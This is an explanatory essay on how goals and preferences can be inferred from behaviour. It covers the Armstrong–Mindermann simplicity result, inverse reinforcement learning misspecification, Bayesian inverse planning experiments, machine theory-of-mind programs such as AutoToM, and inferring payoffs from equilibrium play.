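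Any planner and reward function that explain Ben's behaviour can be turned into a degenerate explanation with two short instructions. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which gives Ben's policy. The second turns that policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "ignore the reward and return this policy". So the shortest explanation of any kind can't be much shorter than a degenerate one. If the shortest takes 10,000 bits and the two instructions add at most 50, the degenerate explanation built from it takes at most 10,050.

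Even if the easiest way to predict Ben is to think about what he wants, an indifferent planner can contain the whole of the usual explanation. Its program could work out what a man would do if he wanted to get up at six and lacked willpower in the morning, and then return that policy. The goal still appears in the calculation, but it counts as part of how Ben's mind works rather than as something he wants.

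Reversing both the planner and the goal also takes only a short instruction, so every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any language in which the conversions are short. They don't prove that the usual explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they give several reasons to expect it. A full account of someone's planner must state how strong each of their biases is, including, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about what is rational, so an explanation that matches someone's judgement contains information about the judge as well as about Ben. Finally, philosophers and economists have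 long looked for a simple way to derive goals from behaviour without finding one. These are good reasons, but such a method could still exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length only as a conjecture.

Much of the conclusion would still hold if the conjecture were false. The usual explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but so would its mirror image, so we still could not pick out the usual explanation by its simplicity.

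The choice of language is a more serious weakness. One could invent a language in which the code "00" stands for the usual explanation of Ben's behaviour and every other explanation is extremely long. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because whoever designed the language already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions add no more than some small number of bits. They leave the size of that number to intuition, and how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

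*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) was submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where one reviewer objected that this number could be large. If it were, the degenerate explanations would be among the simplest only in a very weak sense, because many others would be just as short. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

Even a few bits can matter, because a common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the mirror image of the usual explanation of Ben's behaviour is 10 bits longer, it starts out about a thousand times less likely. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing Ben can't change that ratio. The ratio depends entirely on the language the explanations are written in, and in another reasonable language the mirror image might be shorter.

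Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner only has to run the policy. Choosing the simplest goal gives us no goal at all, and choosing the simplest planner gives us the greedy one. Even if we require the planner and the goal to be about equally complex, an explanation could still qualify by combining an indifferent planner in some situations with a greedy one in others.

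Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function. That is a fair defence of those methods if the aim is to imitate someone, but not if the aim is to find out what they want.

### Goals that help to predict

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, proposed a test for when to attribute goals. Assuming that a mind is at work complicates our account of the world, and we use up some of the evidence working out what the mind wants and how capable it is. The assumption is worthwhile only if it improves our predictions by enough to outweigh both.

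Yudkowsky asks how we know that a random-looking string of thirty coin tosses isn't exactly what some mind wanted. Recording thirty tosses of a fair coin takes 30 bits. If a mind wanted this exact sequence, the result was certain, but specifying the sequence still takes 30 bits, and supposing a mind adds a few more. If the coin then produces the same thirty results again, supposing a mind shortens the description from 60 bits to little more than 30.

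But for a coin that always lands heads, "the coin repeats itself" would save just as much without mentioning a mind. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there must be no better description that leaves out goals. Goals are useful when we can predict where something will end up but not how it will get there, as with a taxi driver in heavy traffic.

The twitching robot fails this test because its utility function is only a copy of its policy, so describing that function takes as much space as it saves. Predictive gain can show that it's worth describing something in terms of goals, but we can't use it to choose between a goal and its opposite, or to work out what Ben wants. All the explanations of his behaviour make the same predictions, so they have the same predictive gain, and the degenerate ones can be described about as briefly as any.

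Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule for responding to its inputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. They give each description a prior probability of one half and then see which better predicts the system's behaviour.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device or an agent. A device reacts only to its last move and what it is facing, so there are 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent takes the best route to one of the balloons, apart from random errors at an unknown rate.

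When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The agent description was then about 100,000 times as probable, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route was good evidence of a goal. When the triangle ran in circles or followed walls, the device description was more probable. The wall-follower's moves are better predicted by a rule of turning whenever it faces a wall than by a goal of avoiding walls.

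One run shows how much the result depends on the assumed planner. The triangle seemed to be heading for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. The agent description is overwhelmingly more probable if we assume that agents can occasionally change their goals, but the device description is more probable if we assume they can't.

This method avoids the Armstrong–Mindermann problem only because the analyst assumes that there are four possible goals and that the planner knows the best route and makes only random mistakes. In the most general version of the theory, a device can be any computer program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, just as it does with an indifferent planner.

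Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute. But this penalty wouldn't count the time an agent description needs for planning, so it could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals. They accept that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer, and call their definition of agency relative.

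### Presuming competence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has developed an approach that favours goals the agent serves unusually well. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) presents a simplified version of it. In its simplest form, the weight of a goal is

2^(−bits needed to describe the goal) ÷ (share of random policies that serve it at least as well)

Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices, so it has 1,024 possible policies. It follows the single best policy for a goal that takes three bits to describe. That goal gets a weight of ⅛ × 1,024, or 128. The ⅛ comes from the three-bit description, and the 1,024 from the fact that only one policy in 1,024 serves the goal that well. If the opposite goal is equally short, its weight is only ⅛, because every policy serves it at least as well as the agent's does. A goal of doing exactly what the agent did also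 fits only one policy in 1,024, but it takes about ten bits to describe, so its weight is about 1.

This method can tell a goal from its opposite, which simplicity alone can't do, but only by assuming that agents are usually good at getting what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model* states this assumption explicitly. We couldn't confirm it by watching Ben, however long we watched.

For Ben, the assumption may well be wrong. His evening and morning choices make four possible policies, and only setting the alarm and obeying it gets him up at six. Ben's policy fails to do this, so all four policies serve the goal of getting up at six at least as well as his does, and that goal gains nothing. Three of the four policies, including Ben's, let him sleep until seven, so the goal of sleeping until seven gains a factor of 4/3. Only Ben's policy achieves the goal of hearing the alarm and going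 back to sleep, so that goal gains a factor of 4. If all three goals are equally easy to describe, the method selects hearing the alarm and going back to sleep as Ben's goal.

We could correct this by looking at the rest of Ben's life. Perhaps he keeps buying louder alarm clocks. But this helps only if we assume that he is better at pursuing his goals when he is shopping than when he is in bed.

According to the post, mistakes should usually look like a lack of skill, because making each one part of the goal would make the goal's description too long. But it also acknowledges that people may be bad at pursuing goals they would endorse, and the simple goal that best fits their behaviour may then be one they would reject. Another worry is that, by this method, chess programs, evolution or thermometers could turn out to have simpler goals than people and pursue them more effectively.

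### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson faced the same problem when he asked how we could interpret a stranger whose language and beliefs are both unknown to us. He answered that we have to assume the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis extended the idea to desires. He argued that we should attribute to people beliefs and desires that make sense of their actions and that someone with their history could reasonably have.

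Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which beliefs matter as much as goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Only four tens can beat her hand. If she wants money, she has probably judged from the cards that she is likely to win. But she may instead be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are opposites, and either would make her call sensible if she held the matching belief. A charitable interpreter would conclude that she wants money, because four tens are so unlikely that she ought to expect to win.

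Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which Orseau and colleagues set out to formalise, also begins with charity. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. The stance is useful if the predictions are good. But because the method assumes rationality from the start, successful predictions don't rule out other combinations of planner and goal that would also have worked.

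Charity therefore supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann show to be necessary. They call these assumptions normative because such assumptions are partly about what counts as reasonable. They also argue that people must share some of them, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers too, so we can't have reached that agreement from behaviour and simplicity alone.

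Davidson would have gone further, because he thought that charity is a condition of having beliefs and desires at all, not an optional assumption about them. This is a good reason to reject a goal attached to an indifferent planner. If what Ben supposedly wants makes no difference to anything he does, it's doubtful that he wants it. But it helps less with the coffee drinker, because in both explanations the person's desires influence some of their actions, and people with different ideas of a reasonable life could disagree about which actions are mistakes.

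An observer could also look inside the agent. If Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are better than even, she wants to win money. If she reads Bob's behaviour and calls when she expects to lose, she wants Bob to win. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would first have to know which part of her reasoning represents her chance of winning. This is hard even in a computer program with named variables, and much harder in a brain.

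### How much a wrong planner distorts the goal

If we must make an assumption about the planner, it matters how accurate the assumption has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study an observer who is wrong about which planner the agent uses. The observer finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. They ask how far this reward function can be from the true one.

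The answer depends on how we measure the distance between two reward functions. Rescaling the rewards changes the numbers but not the agent's choices, while two opposite reward functions can be numerically close if all their rewards are tiny. Skalse and Abate therefore first remove differences that never affect how policies compare, such as those due to shaping, and then rescale the rewards to a standard size. The resulting distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

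"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" concludes that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. It analyses perfect rationality, noisy rationality and a model in which the agent also values keeping its choices varied, as well as mistaken assumptions about parameters such as the discount factor.

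Suppose, for example, that a child is equally likely to choose a sweet now or a toy that will arrive in ten days. An observer who thinks the child's discount factor is 0.9 per day will infer that the toy is worth about 2.9 sweets. If the discount factor is really 0.8, the toy is worth about 9.3. In that case, an observer deciding whether to give the child five sweets or the toy today would pick the sweets and disappoint the child.

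Some errors about an agent's rationality are harmless. If we misjudge how reliably a noisily rational agent chooses the better option, the inferred differences in value between its options change in size, but the ranking of the options stays the same.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If we assume that Ben's mistakes are random, we learn little from one morning in bed, but after three hundred we would be almost certain that he prefers to sleep. More data would only make us more confident in the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate also mention research by Freedman and colleagues showing that it can be catastrophic to be wrong about which options the agent had.

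*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two main ways to make the assumed planner more realistic, which are to add known human biases by hand or to learn the planner from data. But learning the planner requires assumptions too. For example, we might watch people in tasks where we already know what they want, and assume they plan the same way in other tasks.

### Can we measure goal-directedness objectively?

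Some philosophers doubt that there is any objective measure of how goal-directed something is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the agent pursues that goal helps predict the behaviour. By this measure, a mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for wanting cheese, and one that always takes the single best route to the cheese gets the highest.

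Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a maze with no cheese. All routes are equally good, so a mouse that is looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one that isn't. The definition gives both a score of zero. This seems reasonable, since the observer has learned nothing about the mouse's interest in cheese, but it would be wrong to conclude that the mouse has none.

It is harder to decide how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the observer can always add another condition. The score also depends on how the observer models the mouse's decisions and surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

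Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether another program could identify from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace, because the networks only sorted data points into groups, which is hardly a goal in the usual sense. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of program might also explain the result.

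We could answer many of these questions about the mouse by experiment. We could replace the cheese with a different kind, move it to another part of the maze, or feed the mouse beforehand. We would always have finer distinctions left to test, but each experiment would rule out some possible goals.

A measurement can depend on a model without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same answer. Similarly, observers who agree on the goal, the options and the method of comparison will give the mouse the same score. The score doesn't show whether they chose the right goal to test, since the twitching robot would get a perfect score if the goal tested were twitching.

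We can also try to separate what an agent wants from what it can do. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who measure a system's abilities in controlled tests and then calculate how well it would do at a task if it used them fully. A system that does worse is apparently not trying its hardest. But the tests measure its abilities correctly only if it was trying during them, so this method also needs an assumption about the planner.

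Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations and look for patterns such as persistence without first deciding what the agents want. This could show how often a mouse returns to the cheese after someone blocks its path, but not whether a mouse that stops halfway has failed or no longer wants the cheese.

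## How well do people and programs infer goals in practice?

Behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone wants, so people must infer one another's goals by relying on assumptions about how others pursue them. Psychologists have tried to state those assumptions and test whether they reproduce human judgements, and computer scientists have built programs that make similar inferences. Both groups have had considerable success when there are few possible goals and the agent knows its surroundings. Inference is much harder when the agent may be mistaken about the facts.

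### Bayesian inverse planning

The usual method is Bayesian inverse planning. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. For every goal on the list, the observer works out how likely the agent's actions would be if that were its goal. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to one. The likelihoods come from an assumed planner, which is usually noisily rational.

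Suppose someone is crossing a plaza paved in a grid and can step north, south, east or west. A café is two squares east and two north of the start, and a bakery is two squares east and two south. At first we think the two are equally likely to be the goal. At every point in this example, two of the four steps bring the walker closer to the café and two lead away from it, and the same is true of the bakery.

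If the walker takes each helpful step three times as often as each unhelpful one, each helpful step has a probability of 3/8 and each unhelpful one 1/8. With a penalty of 1 per step, these probabilities correspond to a rationality parameter β of about 0.55, because an unhelpful step makes the walk two steps longer.

| Step | Probability if the goal is the café | Probability if the goal is the bakery | Probability of the café after the step |
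|---|---|---|---|
| First: east | 3/8 | 3/8 | 50% |
| Second: north | 3/8 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Third: north | 3/8 | 1/8 | 90% |
| Third, with a detour: south | 1/8 | 3/8 | 50% |

The step east doesn't help distinguish the goals, because it suits both equally. Each step north is three times as likely if the walker wants the café as if they want the bakery, so two of them make the café nine times as likely as the bakery. If the walker turns back south on the third step instead, the odds return to their starting value.

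A third step to the west would leave the café's probability at 75 per cent, because the step is equally wasteful for both goals. We might suspect the walker is going somewhere else, but the method can only divide probability among the goals on the list.

### What people infer from a moving dot

A walker who goes north and then turns back may be careless, may have changed their mind, or may have dropped something off on the way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested which kind of explanation best matches human judgements.

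In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving around a grid that contained a wall and three places marked A, B and C. They were told that each dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each of the three goals was. There were 99 animations in all. In a second experiment, 16 people saw longer stretches of the paths and then rated how likely each goal was to have been the alien's at an earlier point.

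Baker and colleagues correlated the average ratings with the predictions of three inverse planning models and one simple rule. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Model | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal, and any detour is an error | 0.82 | 0.57 |
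| The agent can change its goal on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The agent can make one stop before its final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The agent wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model that allowed goals to change did best in both experiments. In the first, it fitted best with goal changes set to be fairly rare, so people seem to expect others to stick to their goals unless there is good evidence otherwise.

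People also took account of routes that the dot could have used but didn't. In one animation, the dot went round the end of a solid wall, and people rated A and B about equally likely until it turned towards one of them. In another, the dot took the same path, but the wall had a gap that would have been a short cut to B. People then rated B less likely as soon as the dot passed the gap, because the gap made the path round the end a detour to B.

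The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most of the animations the dot's last move pointed to the same goal as its whole path. When the last few moves fitted goals A and B equally well but the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about the same probability. So the evidence that people take the whole path into account comes from a small number of animations designed to test it.

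People seem to start reading behaviour this way in infancy. According to research by Gergely, Csibra and others that Baker and colleagues cite, infants aged six to twelve months can infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning to judgements about whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

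But a high correlation with human ratings doesn't show that either the people or the model were right about the agent. The agent was a dot on a screen and had no goals, so the closest thing to a correct answer is the destination the experimenters chose when they drew its path. In the animation with the gap, that destination was B. People first favoured other goals, then switched to B when the dot turned towards it. The best model did the same, treating the turn as a change of goal. This supports the model as an account of how people think, even though the experimenters had planned the path to B from the start.

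### When the agent may be mistaken

All of these models assume that the agent knows its surroundings. Suppose someone crosses the kitchen and opens an empty cupboard. They may want food and mistakenly think it is there, or they may want the cupboard itself, perhaps to clean it. The models rule out the first explanation, because nobody would look for food in a cupboard they knew was empty.

People's beliefs can also make it hard to tell how much they want something. Suppose the food is worth 10 units of effort to one person, who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and 2.5 units to another, who thinks the chance is 80 per cent. Looking for it is worth 2 units to each of them, so both will go if the trip takes less effort than that, and neither will if it takes more. We could tell them apart by showing them that the cupboard is full, because the first would then make a trip that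 took up to 10 units of effort, and the second only one that took up to 2.5.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people infer beliefs and desires together, using a similar change in what an agent knows. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) had already worked on this problem in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. In the 2017 paper's main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

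Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, even though there is no Mexican truck in the scene. When he walks past the Korean truck, he could be hoping for either of the other two, but he turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, so only the Mexican one explains the trip. This inference works because we know exactly when he learns what is behind the building and assume that his tastes stay the same.

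For each of many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs, the model calculates what the student would see from every position, how this would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to take each step. It assumes that he slightly prefers to walk less, and that he usually, but not always, chooses the best step given his tastes and beliefs. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination, given the steps he took.

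In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's tastes and his initial belief about the far spot in 73 versions of the story. In the second experiment, the participants knew how the agent ranked three food carts but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to infer their positions from his search. For example, if the agent looks at the northern spot, goes on to the western one and then returns to the first, his second choice is probably in the north and his favourite, closed for the day, in the west.

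Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs | Correlation with ratings of cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent already knows all the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| A rule based only on the agent's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

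The model that assumes the agent knows all the facts fails to infer beliefs, and it also infers desires less accurately. If the student knew that the Mexican truck was absent, his walk around the building would be a mistake, and we could infer little about his tastes from it. A wrong assumption about what an agent knows can therefore distort the goal we infer.

The results for beliefs are less impressive than those for desires, because a rule that ignores mental states did almost as well as the model. The rule needed ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters, but its success shows that people could make some of these judgements with a shortcut. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the correlations don't measure how well the model handles someone who behaves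 strangely.

The second experiment also shows that if we know what an agent wants and can see how it searches, we can learn about parts of the world that only the agent can see. In the first experiment, people instead know what is in both parking spots and infer what the agent wants. When neither the goal nor the facts are known, there may be too many explanations to choose between.

### Programs that model other agents

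These psychological models contain a planner that researchers wrote by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), mostly at DeepMind, tried to do without one in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of many different artificial agents in small grid worlds. One part of the network summarises what an agent did in earlier episodes, a second summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next.

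Rabinowitz and colleagues report that a neural network given no formula for rational choice still learned to infer the goals of agents that plan their routes. They report that it also learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs about where things were, and that they could train it to predict those beliefs directly.

But the network still relied on assumptions about planners, which it had learned from the agents it was trained on. In the simplest experiment, each agent moved at random, with its own fixed probability of going in each direction. In some populations nearly every agent had one favourite direction, while in others most agents mixed their moves. A network trained on a single population predicted new agents from that population almost as well as possible, but did worse on agents from a different population. Training on a mixture of populations helped. Such a network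 could therefore be badly wrong about an agent unlike any it was trained on.

More recent programs use large language models, which contain a lot of information about ordinary human behaviour and can generate possible goals and beliefs that nobody has listed in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with inverse planning. Given a story and a question, the language model proposes a few possible goals, beliefs or observations and estimates how likely each part of the story would be given each possibility. The program then applies Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another mental state or looks further back in the story.

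In one test question, a florist called Kavya wants to make a beautiful bouquet and sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them anyway. The program has to judge whether she believes they are fresh. Its first attempt ignores what she wants and does, and gives a probability of 50 per cent. It then adds her goal and her actions, which point to the right answer, that she does believe it, because somebody who wanted a beautiful bouquet wouldn't knowingly use damaged roses. We can infer her belief only because we are told what she wants, since a florist who knew the roses were damaged and wanted to get rid of them would act the same way.

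The program uses GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. On five collections of such questions, some of them with videos, it did better than GPT-4o did alone:

| Test | GPT-4o alone, % correct | AutoToM, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 |

When Zhang and colleagues told the program which mental states to consider for each kind of question, its average score rose only slightly, to 82.7 per cent. So it was already quite good at finding the relevant ones itself. Newer language models have since replaced GPT-4o and the others in the comparison, so these scores don't show whether a current model would still benefit from the extra steps.

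The program stops adding mental states once its answer is certain enough, but a confident answer can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say it sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations, misjudges probabilities when several explanations are similar, or overlooks a mental state that matters. The questions have correct answers only because somebody wrote the stories with particular thoughts in mind.

### Using an inferred goal

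Researchers can also test goal inference by checking whether it helps a program act. *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) puts two agents in a game where they gather wood, iron and grass to make objects such as axes and ropes. Materials are scarce, so each agent benefits from knowing what the other will take. Here the researchers know the agents' true goals because they assigned them.

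The program gets a list of objects that the other agent might want. For each one, it compares the other agent's recent moves with those of an agent that wants only that object. It keeps every goal that fits nearly as well as the best one, because the other agent may be pursuing more than one. In one game, the other agent picks up iron. Of the listed objects, only axes and bridges need iron, so the program drops beds, cloth and ropes.

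Dann and colleagues compared this program with one that ignored the other agent and one that knew the other agent's goals from the start. They tried ten scenarios with four kinds of partner and played each combination 500 times. The program that inferred goals outscored the one that ignored the other agent in all 40 combinations, by 0.79 points on average. It scored only 0.20 points less than the program that knew the goals.

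In one scenario, the other agent wanted to make a stick, but the program's list of possible goals contained only cloth and a plank. The program still scored about 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 when ignoring the other agent and 4.5 when knowing its goal. Planks and sticks both need wood, so the wrong goal led to a partly correct prediction.

In a few combinations, the program that inferred the other agent's goals did better than the one that was given them. Dann and colleagues suggest that this is because the two programs made different assumptions about how the other agent plans. The program that was given the goals assumed that the agent planned for all of them together, while the program that inferred them assumed that it pursued one at a time. When the agent did plan for all its goals together, the program that was given them did better in every scenario. Knowing an agent's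 goals is therefore of limited use to an observer who is wrong about how the agent pursues them.

### Motives are easier to detect than values

The goals in that game lead to visibly different actions. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule compared such goals with values that show less directly in behaviour. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid world where they met guards, merchants and travellers. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. These are moral outlooks, not beliefs about facts, so the study doesn't bear on the problem of the empty cupboard.

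Starace and Soule then trained other neural networks to identify the character from records of its behaviour. The filtered records contained 10,338 episodes and about 1.2 million steps. The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their best result for the moral outlook was 34 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. More training data and larger networks of the same type didn't help much.

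They attribute the difference to how directly each trait affects behaviour. A character that wants wealth keeps collecting valuable things, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, may expect a favour in return or may be looking for allies. The networks recognised chaotic evil characters 59 per cent of the time and lawful neutral ones only 23 per cent.

These percentages may depend as much on the actor as on the difficulty of the problem. In one episode, a prison warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported him to the authorities. The study's scoring still rated this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training probably made its evil characters behave too well. If a character doesn't act on its assigned values, no observer could recover them from its actions. The near-perfect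 result also rests on only four motivations, which were chosen to lead to different behaviour. Networks trained on Llama's characters did worse with characters played by other language models.

### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

In the example of the risky action that led to A or B, two agents agreed about the facts but wanted different things, so an observer couldn't predict what they would do once the odds changed. The same difficulty can arise when an observer knows exactly what an agent wants but not what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when such an observer can still rule out an action.

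Their observer can see the utility that follows from each decision and knows that the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most utility. The agent relies on a causal model of the world, an account of what affects what. In the familiar setting, this model correctly predicts the results of every decision, and the observer has seen enough of each decision to know those results too. Then somebody changes the setting, and the observer tries to predict the agent's choice.

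In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 and tries to get as many good outcomes as possible. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The data show the following pattern for every five patients:

| Patients | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two with good blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
| Three with poor blood pressure | 1 | 1 |

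The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for everyone whose blood pressure was already good, but it may not work for the other three patients, who may differ in ways that the data don't record, such as general fitness. Nobody has seen how those three respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, so the AI could believe anything about that without contradicting the data.

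With treatment 0, the AI must expect one good outcome among the first two patients and may expect anything from none to three among the others. That makes between one and four out of five. With treatment 1, it must expect at least two and may expect all five. We can now work out how each treatment compares with the other in the worst case:

- For treatment 1, the worst case is two good outcomes against four, a gap of 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.
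- For treatment 0, the worst case is one good outcome against five, a gap of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one is better even in its own worst case, which requires a gap above zero. Both gaps are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove this by constructing two causal models that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the AI expects four good outcomes out of five with treatment 1 and one out of five with treatment 0. In the other, it expects two out of five with treatment 1 and four out of five with treatment 0.

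The data do have some value, since without them either gap could be as low as −1. How much they help depends mainly on how common the new situation was in the old setting. When outcomes are either good or bad and the AI knows nothing else about its patients, the general result of Bellot and colleagues reduces to a simple test. Let *z* be the condition that someone imposes, here good blood pressure. The observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

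P₁(good outcome and *z*) > P₀(good outcome and *z*) + 1 − P₀(*z*)

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of patients in the familiar setting under each treatment. The left side is the worst that treatment 1 could do under the new condition, and the right side is the best that treatment 0 could do. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the test fails. Suppose that patients with good blood pressure responded to the treatments as before but made up more than two thirds of the total. The AI would then have to prefer treatment 1, whatever it believed about the rest.

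These are worst cases, and an observer may reasonably think that some causal models are more likely than others. An AI that had studied medicine would probably not expect treatment 0 to become the better one just because blood pressure improved. But no amount of watching the AI in the old setting can confirm this assumption about its beliefs. The observer would learn more from seeing it choose treatments for a few people who take the second drug.

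## What do agents' responses to one another reveal about their payoffs?

An agent that deals with others has to take account of what they do, so the others' behaviour is evidence about what the agent wants. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others', an observer can sometimes learn more about a player's goal by watching its opponent than by watching the player.

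### One player's odds depend on the other's payoffs

Suppose a tram passenger can buy a ticket or dodge the fare, and an inspector can check the tram or stay away. If the inspector always checked, the passenger would always buy a ticket, and checking would be a waste of time. If the inspector never checked, the passenger would never buy one. So in equilibrium both have to be unpredictable. Say the inspector checks a quarter of the time, and the passenger buys a ticket only some of the time.

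Game theorists usually call the players Row and Column. Here are Row's payoffs, with Row as the passenger:

| | Left: the inspector checks (¼ of the time) | Right: the inspector stays away (¾ of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Top: the passenger buys a ticket | *a* | *b* |
| Bottom: the passenger dodges the fare | *c* | *d* |

A passenger who did better on average with one option would always choose it. Since this one uses both, they must be equally good:

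¼*a* + ¾*b* = ¼*c* + ¾*d*

This rearranges to *a* − *c* = 3(*d* − *b*). Against Left, Row gains three times as much from playing Top instead of Bottom as it gains against Right from playing Bottom instead of Top. If the passenger cares only about money and a ticket costs €3, dodging saves €3 when there is no check. Having a ticket must then save €9 when there is a check, so getting caught costs €12.

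The calculation doesn't use the passenger's own frequency of buying, which has to make the inspector indifferent and so carries information about the inspector's payoffs. If the city doubled the fine to €24, the inspector would check only one tram in eight in the new equilibrium. The passenger would dodge as often as before, provided the inspector doesn't care how large the fine is. An observer who watched only the passenger might conclude that the larger fine made no difference.

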